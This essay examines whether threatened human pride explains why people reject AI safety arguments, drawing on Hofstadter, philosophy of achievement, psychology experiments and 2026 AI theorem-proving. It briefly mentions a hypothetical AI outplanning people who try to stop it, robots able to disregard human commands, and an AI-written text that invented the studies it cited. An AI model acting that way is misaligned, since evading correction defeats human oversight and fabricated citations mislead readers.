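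Superintelligence would be a greater blow than any of these, because it would give humans a rival. Copernicus moved the earth from the centre of the universe but put no other beings there. Darwin made humans relatives of the apes but left them cleverer than the apes. Even Mazlish's claim that humans and machines differ in degree leaves open which is ahead, whereas the safety argument assumes that machines would be more capable.

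### Moving the goalposts

People can protect a claim to uniqueness by redefining intelligence, creativity or proof once a machine meets the old definition. This is known as moving the goalposts, and older writers call it the "AI effect". In *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody made a computer do something new, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'" (quoted in Wikipedia's *AI effect*). The computer scientist Larry Tesler described intelligence as "whatever machines haven't done yet" (quoted in Packt's *Always one step ahead*).

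In *This Could Be Important*, a memoir of her sixty years around AI, McCorduck (2019) suspected from the critics' fury that they were defending human superiority. They denied it and told her that machines which don't think like people might not share people's values, which is close to the goals premise of the safety argument. Their fury could also have come from concern about values. Like Turing before her, McCorduck described, in a short piece for the website Edge, a generation of Western intellectuals "who took their identity mainly from their intelligence".

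Some changes of definition are honest corrections. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it was generally intelligent, in which case it might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. Davis recalled this passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, after IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue won without general intelligence, so anyone who had used chess as a test of it had been mistaken and was right to drop the test. Hofstadter himself concluded that chess is "more mechanical than we had realized".

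A critic who honestly changes the definition can say what the machine lacks and name a new test before a machine passes it. Turing doubted that people with their heads in the sand would be interested in any criteria. He also found that explaining how a machine might do something did not impress them, because they thought any mechanical method "really rather base". Every method an engineer can write down is mechanical, so no machine could satisfy them.

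AI companies can also change the standard for machine intelligence, and those that promise AGI have an obvious interest in a definition they can meet. Noema's *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* accuses OpenAI of changing the standard when it defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The essay objects that this definition leaves out everything people do that has no market price.

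None of these definitions affects how dangerous a system is. A machine that could outplan everyone who tried to stop it would be equally dangerous whether people called its planning "intelligence" or "just computation".

### Hofstadter and the mazurka

Hofstadter has described the feeling of being diminished in detail. He thought machine intelligence was possible, because he regarded the brain as a physical object that obeys physical laws, but he expected it to take hundreds of years. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he wrote that the idea that a cheap music box could produce new pieces worthy of Chopin or Bach was a "grotesque and shameful misestimation" of the human spirit. He later said he would have staked his life on that passage.

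Then he came across EMI, a program that wrote music in the styles of famous composers. He sat down at his piano, played one of its mazurkas "in the style of Chopin" and was deeply troubled. When he lectured at the Eastman School of Music, a pianist played two mazurkas, a little-known one by Chopin and one by EMI, and he asked the audience which was which. Many of the music faculty got it wrong.

In her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a meeting in May 2014 where Douglas Hofstadter told about twenty Google engineers that he was terrified of AI. The engineers looked mystified, and Mitchell was confused too at first. She then worked out that he feared intelligence and creativity would turn out to be too easy to produce, a "bag of tricks", and that this worried him more than AI becoming too clever or malicious.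 He told her that if a small chip could trivialise minds as subtle as Chopin's, "it would destroy my sense of what humanity is about".

EMI had not outdone Chopin, though. Its mazurka imitated a style that Chopin had invented, and imitating a style is usually easier than inventing one. A simple process also doesn't make the music any less beautiful. But EMI gave Hofstadter reason to doubt his inference that Chopin's mazurkas showed a deep inner life, because a program with no such life could apparently write something that sounded much the same.

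By 2023 Hofstadter had changed his mind about how far off machine intelligence was. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast interview from that year, Kim asked him what terrified him. He said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon leave the human race "in the dust", perhaps in five years or in twenty. He thought it "certainly conceivable" that the machines would destroy humanity. If they did not, he said, they might still become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. He felt "diminished" and "extremely inferior", and thought the human mind might not be as mysterious as he had supposed.

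Hofstadter was dazzled but also critical. He mentioned a recent "proof" by ChatGPT that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, although n = 1 gives 4. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes his warning that it is a "deep mistake" to treat such systems as perfectly reliable authorities.

Hofstadter had ordinary reasons for spending decades thinking that success in AI was remote. The computers he grew up with failed at the slightest typing error, and a psychologist who was also a chess champion had persuaded him that experts rely on recognising patterns, which programs of the time did badly. He also hated the idea of quick success, which someone could cite as evidence that wounded pride makes people reject AI. But he didn't avoid the subject, and organised symposia on superintelligent machines in 1999 and 2000. His dread may have slowed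 him down, but he changed his mind when the evidence changed, even though the conclusion depressed him.

### Three things people may feel they are losing

People can feel threatened by a machine's success in at least three ways, which don't all arise at once. Hofstadter was upset by a program that was no better than Chopin, while a chess champion may be upset only by a program that beats him.

| What people may lose | What it would take | The case of chess |
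|---|---|---|
| Being unique | A machine can do the task at all | By the mid-1970s, programs played like good amateurs |
| Being best | A machine does the task better than any human | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| The worth of what people have already done | The machine's success makes earlier human work less valuable | Kasparov's victories before 1997 would have to be worth less |

The capability premise, that machines could surpass human abilities, threatens people's position as the best thinkers. Machines can already do many things that only humans once could, including playing chess and writing essays, and people can see this without hearing a safety argument. But a machine's success can reduce the worth of past human achievements only if that worth depended on nothing else doing better.

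### The explanation in four steps

Someone who thinks that threatened pride explains why people reject AI safety arguments has to claim roughly the following:

1. AI safety arguments assume that machines will surpass humans at nearly every intellectual task.
2. If machines surpass humans, human achievements are worth less.
3. People find this conclusion painful and want to avoid it.
4. So they reject the assumption that machines will surpass humans, and the safety argument with it.

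The first step is fair, although advocates give reasons for the assumption, and many describe only what would happen if people built such machines. The third step is a psychological claim that researchers have begun to study in the laboratory.

The explanation works if listeners believe the second step, even if it is false, but its truth still matters. If human achievements would keep their worth, an advocate could say so at the start and remove the motive for resisting. If they would not, the listener has noticed a real drawback of superintelligence, and denying that the machines are coming won't remove it.

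### What makes something an achievement

The philosopher Gwen Bradford has worked out what achievements are and why they matter. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, a summary of her book *Achievement*, defines an achievement as a process that leads to some product and meets two conditions:

- The process is difficult. Climbing Mount Everest is an achievement, but taking a helicopter to the top is not. Tying a shoelace is no achievement for most people, but it is for a man with one arm.
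- The person carries it out competently. Winning the lottery is not an achievement, however unlikely it was.

An achievement can be valuable even if its product is worthless. Nobody needs a runner to cross a finishing line, and standing on a mountain does no good in itself. Bradford thinks achievements are valuable mainly because they exercise two capacities characteristic of humans, reason and the will. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the point with a dissertation. Its author is proud of more than the knowledge in it, because she would not feel the same pride if she had got that knowledge from a magic pill.

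On this account, the second step of the explanation fails because a machine built in 2026 can't change how difficult a proof was for the person who found it in 1900, or how competent that person was.

A rival theory gives more support to the second step. *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out that Bradford has trouble with a poet who writes superb short poems without effort, since she measures difficulty by effort. *The Competition Account of Achievement‐Value* (2019) avoids this problem by measuring difficulty by how hard other people would have to work to compete. The effortless poet then counts as a high achiever, because hardly anyone else could match her. But if machines also count as competitors, and can match her in a second, her poems are no longer difficult and lose the value that came from difficulty.

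### Chess and Go after computers

People seem to have decided that superior machines do not diminish human achievement. No human can now beat the best chess programs, but players still study for years, hold a world championship and ban computer help as cheating. They would have no reason to ban it if only the quality of the moves mattered.

The Go player Lee Sedol lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016 and retired in 2019. He explained that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". In *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, Karlan notes that Lee may also have had political reasons for leaving Korean Go, and asks what exactly Lee had lost.

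Karlan doubts that being the greatest player of all, the most obvious thing a superior machine takes away, is worth much in itself. If the universe contained only five Go players, all of them bad, being the greatest of them would hardly matter. If two brilliant players fought a long series of games and one always won narrowly, almost all the value would lie in the games. Karlan adds that being the fastest human sprinter is no less of an achievement because a fighter jet can outpace Usain Bolt.

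Karlan rejects as implausible the reply that thinking is different from running because people have always known that horses are faster than they are, but had no rivals at Go until recently. That difference does help explain why losing to a machine at Go hurts more than being outrun by a jet, for the reason Turing gave about intellectual people, but the pain doesn't show that the loss is large.

Karlan also doubts that AlphaGo achieved anything, because Go was not difficult for it in any obvious sense. *Artificial achievements* (2023) argues that AlphaGo's victory over Lee does have the essential features of an achievement on Bradford's own account. Lee's games keep their value either way. One climber's ascent of Everest doesn't diminish another's, and that should still be true if one of them is a machine.

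Games are an easy case, however, since nobody needs their results. William Shanks, a Victorian mathematician, calculated π to 707 digits by hand and published the result in 1873, but a mistake at digit 527 made the rest wrong. He later spent years on a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers. Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas, remarks in the essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* that by the 1940s a machine could have produced the table in a day. Shanks's patience was no less impressive, but nobody needed another person to do that work.

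### A theorem that aliens proved first

Suppose a mathematician works for ten years to prove a hard theorem that has no practical use. Later, a signal from space reveals that aliens proved it a million years ago.

Her proof was as difficult as she thought, and she found it herself. Before then, no human knew that the theorem was true. By Bradford's standard she has lost nothing. If aliens counted as competitors, her achievement would have been a poor one all along, and so might every other human achievement, depending on which aliens exist. That is hard to believe, which is a good reason not to count every possible thinker as a competitor. For the same reason, we should not count machines that nobody had built when she did her work.

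The mathematician can no longer say that she was first, and people care about being first. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, a month after Roald Amundsen, and was devastated to have got there "without the reward of priority". But Scott knew he was in a race, while the mathematician had never heard of her rivals.

Lederman similarly imagines learning that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. He argues that nobody would think Fleming's life had gone worse, because Fleming was the one who relieved human suffering. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about, such as cures, understanding and the discoverer's joy. The useless theorem is a harder case for his view because it cured nobody, but it still brought understanding to people who lacked it.

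The aliens kept their proof to themselves until she had finished, but an AI may publish its proof before she starts. As Lederman writes, "A territory, once seen, can't be seen first again." If machines prove everything worth proving, people will no longer be able to discover anything new to humanity. By late 2026 this had become a practical concern in mathematics. Prindle Institute's *The Value of Human-Made Goods* mentions months of AI results in the field and an Anthropic employee who announced that they had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with help from the company's model Claude.

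A mathematician could still work out a proof without looking at the machine's, just as people bake bread when they could buy better. Bradford takes such hobbies as a sign that people value difficulty for its own sake. But the home baker isn't feeding anyone who would otherwise go hungry, and a mathematician who repeats a published proof isn't adding to what humanity knows. Karlan also worries that AI will make great achievements easier for people who are already well off and harder for everyone else.

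The second step of the explanation is therefore false for past achievements and partly true for future ones. Superior machines would leave Chopin's mazurkas and Fleming's penicillin as valuable as they are now, but they could deprive people of the chance to make such discoveries. Lederman accepts that this would be a loss but thinks love, friendship and new works of art could more than make up for it.

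### From wounded pride to rejecting the warning

Lee, Hofstadter and Lederman all felt diminished, or feared that they would be, but none of them denied that machines could surpass people. Lee retired because a machine had done so. Lederman has had weekly fits of dread since ChatGPT appeared, and takes superhuman AI seriously enough to write about life after it. These three show that the pain doesn't always lead to denial, but they are not a fair sample, because someone who had pushed the painful thought away would be unlikely to write an essay about it.

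A person can also believe that machines will surpass humans but not that they will be dangerous. McCorduck quotes Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in 2012 that AI would reach the human level by about 2029 and multiply our civilisation's intelligence a billionfold by 2045. Kurzweil looks forward to this. He rejects the safety argument's pessimism, but he can't be protecting a belief in human superiority, because he has already given it up. Hofstadter, by contrast, became afraid because he thought the machines would be superior. For someone like him, feeling diminished makes the warning more believable, or at least more frightening.

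Others doubt that machines will surpass human intelligence but fear them anyway. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, at least 14% of Americans must have thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence and also likely that it would destroy humanity.

The AI researchers in Field's survey spread their objections fairly evenly over all four premises. If wounded pride were the main reason for rejecting safety arguments, they should have objected most often to the capability premise, the only one about machines becoming better than we are.

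AI researchers may have a different kind of pride at stake. The premise that machines will surpass humans is flattering to them, because such a machine would be their greatest achievement. But the rest of the argument implies that their life's work could end in disaster. Hofstadter told Kim about an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work. A researcher who wanted to avoid that regret would have a strong motive to believe that the machines will be safe, but no motive to deny that they will be brilliant.

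The *Noema* essay comes closer to the four-step explanation. It objects to calling AI "superhuman" partly because, it argues, the word devalues the idea of a human being, which is nearly the second step. Its separate reason is that the systems feel nothing and do not think. Whether that claim is true doesn't depend on how it affects human dignity, and a system that feels nothing could still pursue the wrong goal.

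## Experiments on the threat to human uniqueness

Distinctiveness threat is the discomfort people feel when they learn that another group, or a machine, shares something they thought only their own group had. Psychologists first studied it between groups of people, as part of social identity theory, which holds that people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to. *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, a 2016 paper on robots by Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten, summarises the earlier research. People want their own group to differ from others because the differences tell them what makes it unique. When another group becomes too similar, they try to restore the difference, usually in a way that favours their own group.

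Impostors provoke this reaction strongly. Ferrari and colleagues cite an experiment in which gay participants thought a straight person who claimed to be gay blurred the boundary between the groups. Ferrari's team expected people to react similarly to a robot that could pass for human.

### Reading about AI or about trees

The best-known experiments on AI and human uniqueness come from Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, who published five studies with 5,111 participants in 2023. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?*, reports that they got the idea while AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. They noticed that when people discussed such milestones, the talk soon turned to what AI couldn't yet do. To find out whether news about AI changes people's idea of what a human is, they proceeded as follows:

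1. They listed 20 human traits. Ten were traits they thought AI shares, such as using logic, using language, remembering things and forecasting the future. The other ten were traits they thought distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour, being moral, holding beliefs, having desires and feeling love.
2. They asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were on each trait. People rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared traits and large for the distinctive ones.
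3. They gave about 800 other people one of two articles. Half read "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and half read about the remarkable attributes of trees.
4. They asked these readers how essential each of the 20 traits is to being human.

People rated distinctively human traits as more essential to being human if they had read about AI rather than about trees. Santoro and Monin call this the "AI Effect", a name earlier writers had given to the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it.

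Monin calls the change a "bump", but neither Simmons nor the two researchers' own summary for SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, gives its size. With two groups of 400, a study can fairly reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small. The result is therefore good evidence that reading about AI shifts the ratings, but the shift may be small.

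Santoro and Monin used their later studies to test other explanations. Perhaps any article that describes a non-human thing in human terms, as an article on AI does, would make readers think harder about what sets people apart. Participants might also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. The effect remained after these checks. In the last study, the researchers told people that AI was improving without giving them an article to read, and that was enough to produce the same effect.

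Readers came to see traits such as humour and love as more essential to being human, but still thought logic and language were just as essential. Santoro and Monin had wrongly predicted that readers would downgrade the traits that humans share with AI.

A reader could also give these answers without feeling threatened. Reading about what machines can do also reminds people of what they can't do, and that alone may lead someone to rate love as more essential.

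The ratings also have no obvious consequence for the safety argument. The capability premise depends mostly on traits from the shared list, such as logic and forecasting, and readers went on valuing those. Two of the distinctive traits, holding beliefs and having desires, relate more to the goals premise. A person who thinks that only humans have desires may doubt that an AI could pursue anything. But the same list includes being moral, and the warnings describe roughly a very capable machine without morality.

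### After ChatGPT

Santoro and Monin's participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. In their summary for SPSP, the researchers ask whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened. Nobody seems to have repeated the tree experiment since.

A smaller study with ChatGPT had more mixed results. The developmental psychologist pilyoung, in *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, summarises an online survey of 133 people by Oliver Jacobs, Farid Pazhoohi and Alan Kingstone. Participants answered questions about the mind's capacity to act and to feel, looked at examples of ChatGPT answering difficult questions, and then answered the first questions again. The second time, they rated their own minds higher on both capacities but thought the human mind in general was less unique.

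This is consistent with Santoro and Monin, because a person can think love is essential to being human and also suspect that it is less exclusive to humans than it used to be. It suggests that people may defend themselves while conceding that humans in general are less distinctive. Like some of the message tests, though, the survey compared people's answers only with their own earlier ones.

How much a machine differs from people may also matter. Kim and McGill found in *AI-induced dehumanization* that when a virtual assistant or robot shows social and emotional skills, people credit it with a humanlike mind and then see real people, particularly employees, as less human. Dolan (2025) reports in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* that the effect reversed when the machine's abilities were plainly superhuman. If that holds for AI more widely, a friendly chatbot could weaken people's sense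 of being special more than a superintelligence would.

### The same painting with a different label

Art offers a more direct test, because researchers can keep the work the same and change only what they say about its maker. Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023), in *Defending humankind*, did this in four experiments with 1,708 people. UBC News' *People dislike AI art because it threatens their humanity* (2023) describes two of them. Participants looked at two paintings, or listened to two pieces of music, and were told that a human had made one and an AI the other. The researchers had assigned these labels at random, and both works came from the same kind of maker.

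People strongly preferred whichever work carried the human label. They thought it was more creative, felt more awe and were willing to pay more for it. The preference was strongest among people who believed that creativity is uniquely human. Guanzhong Du, one of the researchers, told UBC News that learning about creative AI "may be very threatening" to such people because it challenges their view of what humans are.

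The bias is well established. *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation* (Małecki et al., 2025) lists nine studies, including this one, in which people appreciated works less when they believed an AI had made them. In the first experiment in *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork*, with 249 people, those who thought the artist was an AI reported feeling less emotion, by 0.35 standard deviations, and credited the artist with less sensitivity, by 0.68 standard deviations. *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* (Petrova, 2026) reported experiments in which people felt less awe at supposedly AI-made art and, as a result, less empathy for its subjects. People also seem to judge who made a work by how much they like it. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), when they love an AI-generated work, they think a human made it.

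Threat is only one possible cause of this bias. Somebody who believes that only humans can be creative will rate a painting as less creative on learning that an AI made it, whether or not the news upsets them. PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* notes that Millet and colleagues' experiments did not establish why people with this belief rated the AI works lower, and that all the participants came from two Western countries.

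People may also have good reasons to care who made a painting. Bradford argues that an achievement has to be difficult for whoever does it, so a picture that a program made in a few seconds may not qualify. Buyers may also want to support living artists, or may object to companies training models on artists' work without permission. Labelling a painting as AI-made can therefore reasonably affect its price, but the same label on a proof would be a poor reason to change one's mind about the proof.

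### Judging AI's reasoning and working beside it

*A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025) addressed the capability premise more directly by asking people to judge reasoning instead of beauty. Participants read two unlabelled texts on the same topic, one by an AI and one by a human, and rated how well each was argued. One group of 80 had some instruction in logical reasoning beforehand, and another group of 49 had none.

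Both groups preferred the human text on average. The gap was 0.64 points in the group without instruction in reasoning and 0.32 in the group with it, mainly because the instructed group rated the human text lower. Even without labels, at least nine in ten people in each group correctly guessed which text was the AI's.

People who preferred the AI text praised its evidence and clear structure, while those who preferred the human text complained that the AI gave no examples and didn't show its reasoning. The critics were right to be suspicious of the evidence, because the AI had invented the studies it cited. Cun and colleagues conclude that people's existing opinions of AI's reasoning influence how they rate its writing.

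That may be so, but the experiment used only one AI text, and it was not clearly as good as the human one. Participants in the first part also described their views of AI writing in the same session as they rated the texts. A reader who found the AI text shallow could easily have gone on to say that AI writing is shallow, in which case the text influenced the opinion rather than the other way around.

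A survey of Polish students links belief in human uniqueness to attitudes at work. Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate*, questioned 296 students aged 18 to 30, more than a third of them in psychology or cognitive science. They measured attitudes to AI as a coworker with a new four-item scale, and compared these with three other measures:

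- anxiety about interacting with AI
- anxiety about AI with human characteristics, such as emotions
- belief that humans are unique or superior

Students who scored higher on any of the three measures were less favourable to AI as a coworker. The measures were also correlated with one another, so students who believed more strongly in human uniqueness tended to be more anxious about AI. A general dislike of AI could produce all of these correlations.

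Even studies that measure the feeling of threat may not show that it causes people's reactions. One of the six studies in the 2026 paper *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* examined whether people who feel their uniqueness is under threat are more put off by humanlike machines. Participants reported how threatened they felt only after saying how willing they were to work with the machine, so the paper treats the link as a correlation. Someone who has just refused to work with a robot may report feeling threatened to explain the refusal.

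### Denial

These experiments measured which traits people value, which paintings they like and which coworkers they would accept. None measured how likely people thought an AI catastrophe was. Connecting the results to the safety argument requires an assumption about what people do once they feel threatened, and two plausible assumptions have opposite consequences.

One possible response to this threat is to deny that machines are capable. *The Eternal Robot*, a study of how people think about robots, suggests that accepting another being as our equal could hurt our self-esteem, so people stress the differences. For example, they say that playing Go isn't real intelligence because the program can't play the guitar. A person who reasons this way should reject the premise that machines are capable and worry less about AI, as the wounded-pride explanation requires.

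*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of denial. In six experiments, the researchers asked people about imaginary robots indistinguishable from humans in appearance and mind. In the first, 204 people saw a picture of either a present-day robot or a real person, whom the researchers described as either a human or an advanced robot. People felt less comfortable interacting with the person described as a robot than with the one described as a human, though the pictures came from the same set.

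The later experiments traced this discomfort to qualities that people denied the robots, such as consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning. They did so partly because of their beliefs about biology, since a robot is not a living organism, and partly out of self-interest. When the researchers described the robots as workers in hazardous places, people became less willing to accept that a robot could understand being harmed. De Freitas and colleagues compare this to how meat eaters play down the minds of animals.

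People can reasonably doubt that a machine is conscious, even if it behaves exactly like a person, and philosophers have never agreed on a test. More importantly, the participants denied that the robots had souls and feelings. The safety argument depends on neither, so this kind of denial would not refute its premise about capability.

### Rivalry

Threatened people may instead come to see machines as a rival group, and people tend to think badly of rivals. In that case the threat should make them worry more.

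In the first of their experiments on robots, Ferrari and colleagues found that people saw more human-looking robots as a greater threat to humans. They showed 182 Italians pictures of one kind of robot each. Some saw mechanical robots, such as one shaped like a snake. Others saw humanoids, which have a roughly human shape but visible machinery, or androids, which copy the human body closely. Participants then rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): that the robot lessened the value of human existence, could damage relations between people, could easily be used for evil and would "soon control humans". The average rating was 2.19 for mechanical robots, 2.62 for humanoids and 3.23 for androids.

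In the second experiment, 51 psychology students rated all three kinds of robot for damage and for how much they blurred the boundary between humans and machines. Androids scored 4.47 for blurring and mechanical robots 1.73. The damage ratings followed the same order, and a statistical analysis suggested that blurring explained part of the difference in those ratings. Ferrari and colleagues found a similar pattern for each of the four statements, including the one about control.

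These results come closer than any others in this research to linking distinctiveness threat with belief in AI risk, but they have limits. The average of 3.23 for androids is on the "disagree" side of the scale, so most people who saw them were not very worried. People were also reacting to the robot's appearance, whereas the safety argument is about what a system can do. How much of a mind they attributed to the robot did not explain their concern. A robot that passes for human would also be useful to a swindler, so people could reasonably think it easier to use for evil without feeling that it threatened their identity.

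Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, tested something closer to the correction premise. They showed Americans a video of robots doing various tasks. Some participants learned that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, while others learned that the robots could only obey. The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat, both to human identity and to jobs, resources and safety. They also viewed robots more negatively and opposed robotics research more strongly.

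Both kinds of threat helped explain the opposition, but the threat to jobs, resources and safety was often the stronger factor. We would expect this from people who were simply considering the consequences, since a robot that can ignore commands is more dangerous than one that can't. The description changed what the robots could do as well as what they meant for human pride, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of pride.

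The table sets out how close each study came to measuring belief in AI risk.

| Study | What people judged | Closest point to AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Santoro and Monin | How essential traits are to being human | None |
| Millet and colleagues | Creativity, awe and preference for artworks | None |
| Cun and colleagues | The quality of reasoning in two texts | One ability relevant to the capability premise |
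| Sikorski and colleagues | AI as a coworker | Anxiety about AI |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Comfort with robots and the qualities of their minds | Whether robots have minds like ours |
| Ferrari and colleagues | Damage to humans and their identity | Whether the robot will "soon control humans" |
| Złotowski and colleagues | Threats from robots and support for research | Threat to human safety |

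On this evidence, feeling that machines threaten human distinctiveness is linked to more concern about machines at least as often as to less. This counts against the view that wounded pride explains why people reject AI safety arguments, although disliking robots is different from believing a forecast about AI. Someone who finds androids repellent and wants research on them to stop may still think it absurd that software could end humanity.

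Denial and rivalry could also operate in the same person and cancel out. Suppose that, on seven-point scales, a threat to human uniqueness lowers people's rating of AI's capability by 0.4 points, and that each point of capability adds 0.5 points to their concern. Suppose that the threat also raises their sense of rivalry by 0.5 points, and that each point of rivalry adds 0.4 points to concern. The total change in concern is then:

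(−0.4 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.4) = −0.2 + 0.2 = 0

A study that measured only concern would find nothing, although the threat had affected people in two ways.

### A study that could separate them

An experiment would have to measure capability and rivalry separately, and threaten people's pride without giving them new information about AI. It could run as follows:

1. Everyone reads the same factual account of what current AI systems can do.
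2. Researchers assign each person at random to one of three further texts. The first argues that these systems make human achievements worth less. The second argues that human achievements keep their worth, as they have in chess. The third is about something else.
3. Half of each group, chosen at random, say how threatened they feel. The other half skip this question, in case asking it changes the later answers.
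4. Everyone reads a short safety argument and estimates the probability of each of its four premises, given the ones before it. They also give an overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe.
5. They say how far they see AI as a rival to humans.
6. They forecast how AI systems will score on several tests over the next six months, and earn a bonus if they are accurate.

The first two texts must differ only in what they say about human worth. Hofstadter's fear that creativity is a "bag of tricks", for example, would be unsuitable because it is also a claim about how easy it is to build a creative machine, and readers could reasonably raise their estimate of AI's capability in response.

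The paid forecasts would help distinguish participants who doubt that machines will be capable from those who have only redefined thinking. A participant who insists that machines can't really think, but bets that they will pass next spring's tests, belongs to the second group.

| Measure | If threatened people deny | If threatened people see a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Capability premise | Falls | Stays the same or rises |
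| Paid forecasts of AI's scores | Fall, if the disbelief is real | Stay the same or rise |
| Goals, correction and catastrophe premises | Stay about the same | At least one rises |
| Sense of rivalry | Stays about the same | Rises |
| Overall estimate of catastrophe | Falls | Rises |

As with the experiment on tone, detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,600 people per group, or 4,800 across the three groups. That is slightly fewer than Santoro and Monin recruited for their five studies. To test Turing's guess about intellectual people, the researchers should recruit a separate sample of academics and compare their answers with the public's.

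## How mathematicians reacted to AI proofs in 2026

In 2026 AI systems began proving theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Mathematicians value such proofs more than almost anything else they do, so their reactions were a test of the wounded-pride explanation outside the laboratory, on people with a great deal to lose. If threatened pride leads people to deny that machines can surpass them, many mathematicians should have denied it.

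### The results from May to November

Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count how many famous ones were solved each year. There were about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none solved with the help of a language model, and 13 in 2026, all solved with such help. In May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. In July, just before the International Congress of Mathematicians, Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture in algebra with an equation short enough for a tweet (Howlett, 2026, *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*). OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September. Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians involved, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", according to the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) in *After Math*.

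On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI's model solved 63% of them completely and special cases of another 27%. For 42% of the problems, it also supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal at the frontier of mathematics. The model failed to solve most of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI tried it on. Even so, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that one of the proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics (quoted in The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, 2026).

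On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published a four-page statement and about 17 million lines of Lean. By 21 November the organisations behind Lean had checked the proof and accepted it, according to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026). The checks also confirmed that the code states the real hypothesis and doesn't exploit a loophole in the software. Nobody has read the whole proof, and Alpöge estimates that a version for human readers would run to more than 250,000 pages.

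### Grief

Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, took the October release hard. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) quotes him as saying "Tuesday night, I cried and it woke up my daughter" and "They have annihilated my field of research."

On 30 August, Duminil-Copin (2026) wrote in *Care for a little more AI?* that the leading AI models were far better than he was at many mathematical tasks and would probably be first to prove the most famous conjecture in his field. He works on percolation, the study of how connected paths form at random, such as the paths water takes through porous rock. In the standard model, each link in an endless grid is open with some probability, and an infinite connected cluster appears once that probability passes a critical value. The conjecture says that there is no infinite cluster exactly at the critical value. Within days, news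 spread that Claude had proved it. The Swedish probabilist Häggström, who had also spent much of his early career on percolation, wrote in *What a crazy time to be alive* (2026) that he found this more shocking than any of the year's earlier breakthroughs.

Duminil-Copin had tried to prove the conjecture himself and failed, but he considered his work on it a success. He had met his main co-author in percolation through it and gained dozens of ideas that he later used on other problems. He had hoped that a young mathematician would one day show everybody what they had missed.

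Steven Strogatz of Cornell University, who also cried, told Thompson about a letter in which Archimedes predicted that later discoverers would add to his theorems. Strogatz felt that Archimedes was writing to people like him. He described "enormous grief" among mathematicians, though he felt exhilarated on some days. He knew that outsiders were mocking them as a guild trying to protect itself.

Thompson acknowledges that some of this grief is about status and jobs. But Strogatz and Duminil-Copin mostly mourn discoveries that people will no longer get to make. Neither suggests that the theorems of Archimedes, or their own, are worth less than before.

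Other mathematicians were angrier about how OpenAI had behaved. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected first responses to the October release on Proofs and Prompts, a site where mathematicians discuss AI. Henry Wilton wrote there that open problems are a resource the community has built over decades or centuries, and that they give mathematicians a yardstick and long-term goals. He objected that OpenAI had named no authors, bypassed the journals and not shared its failure rates. He also said checking the proofs would take months.

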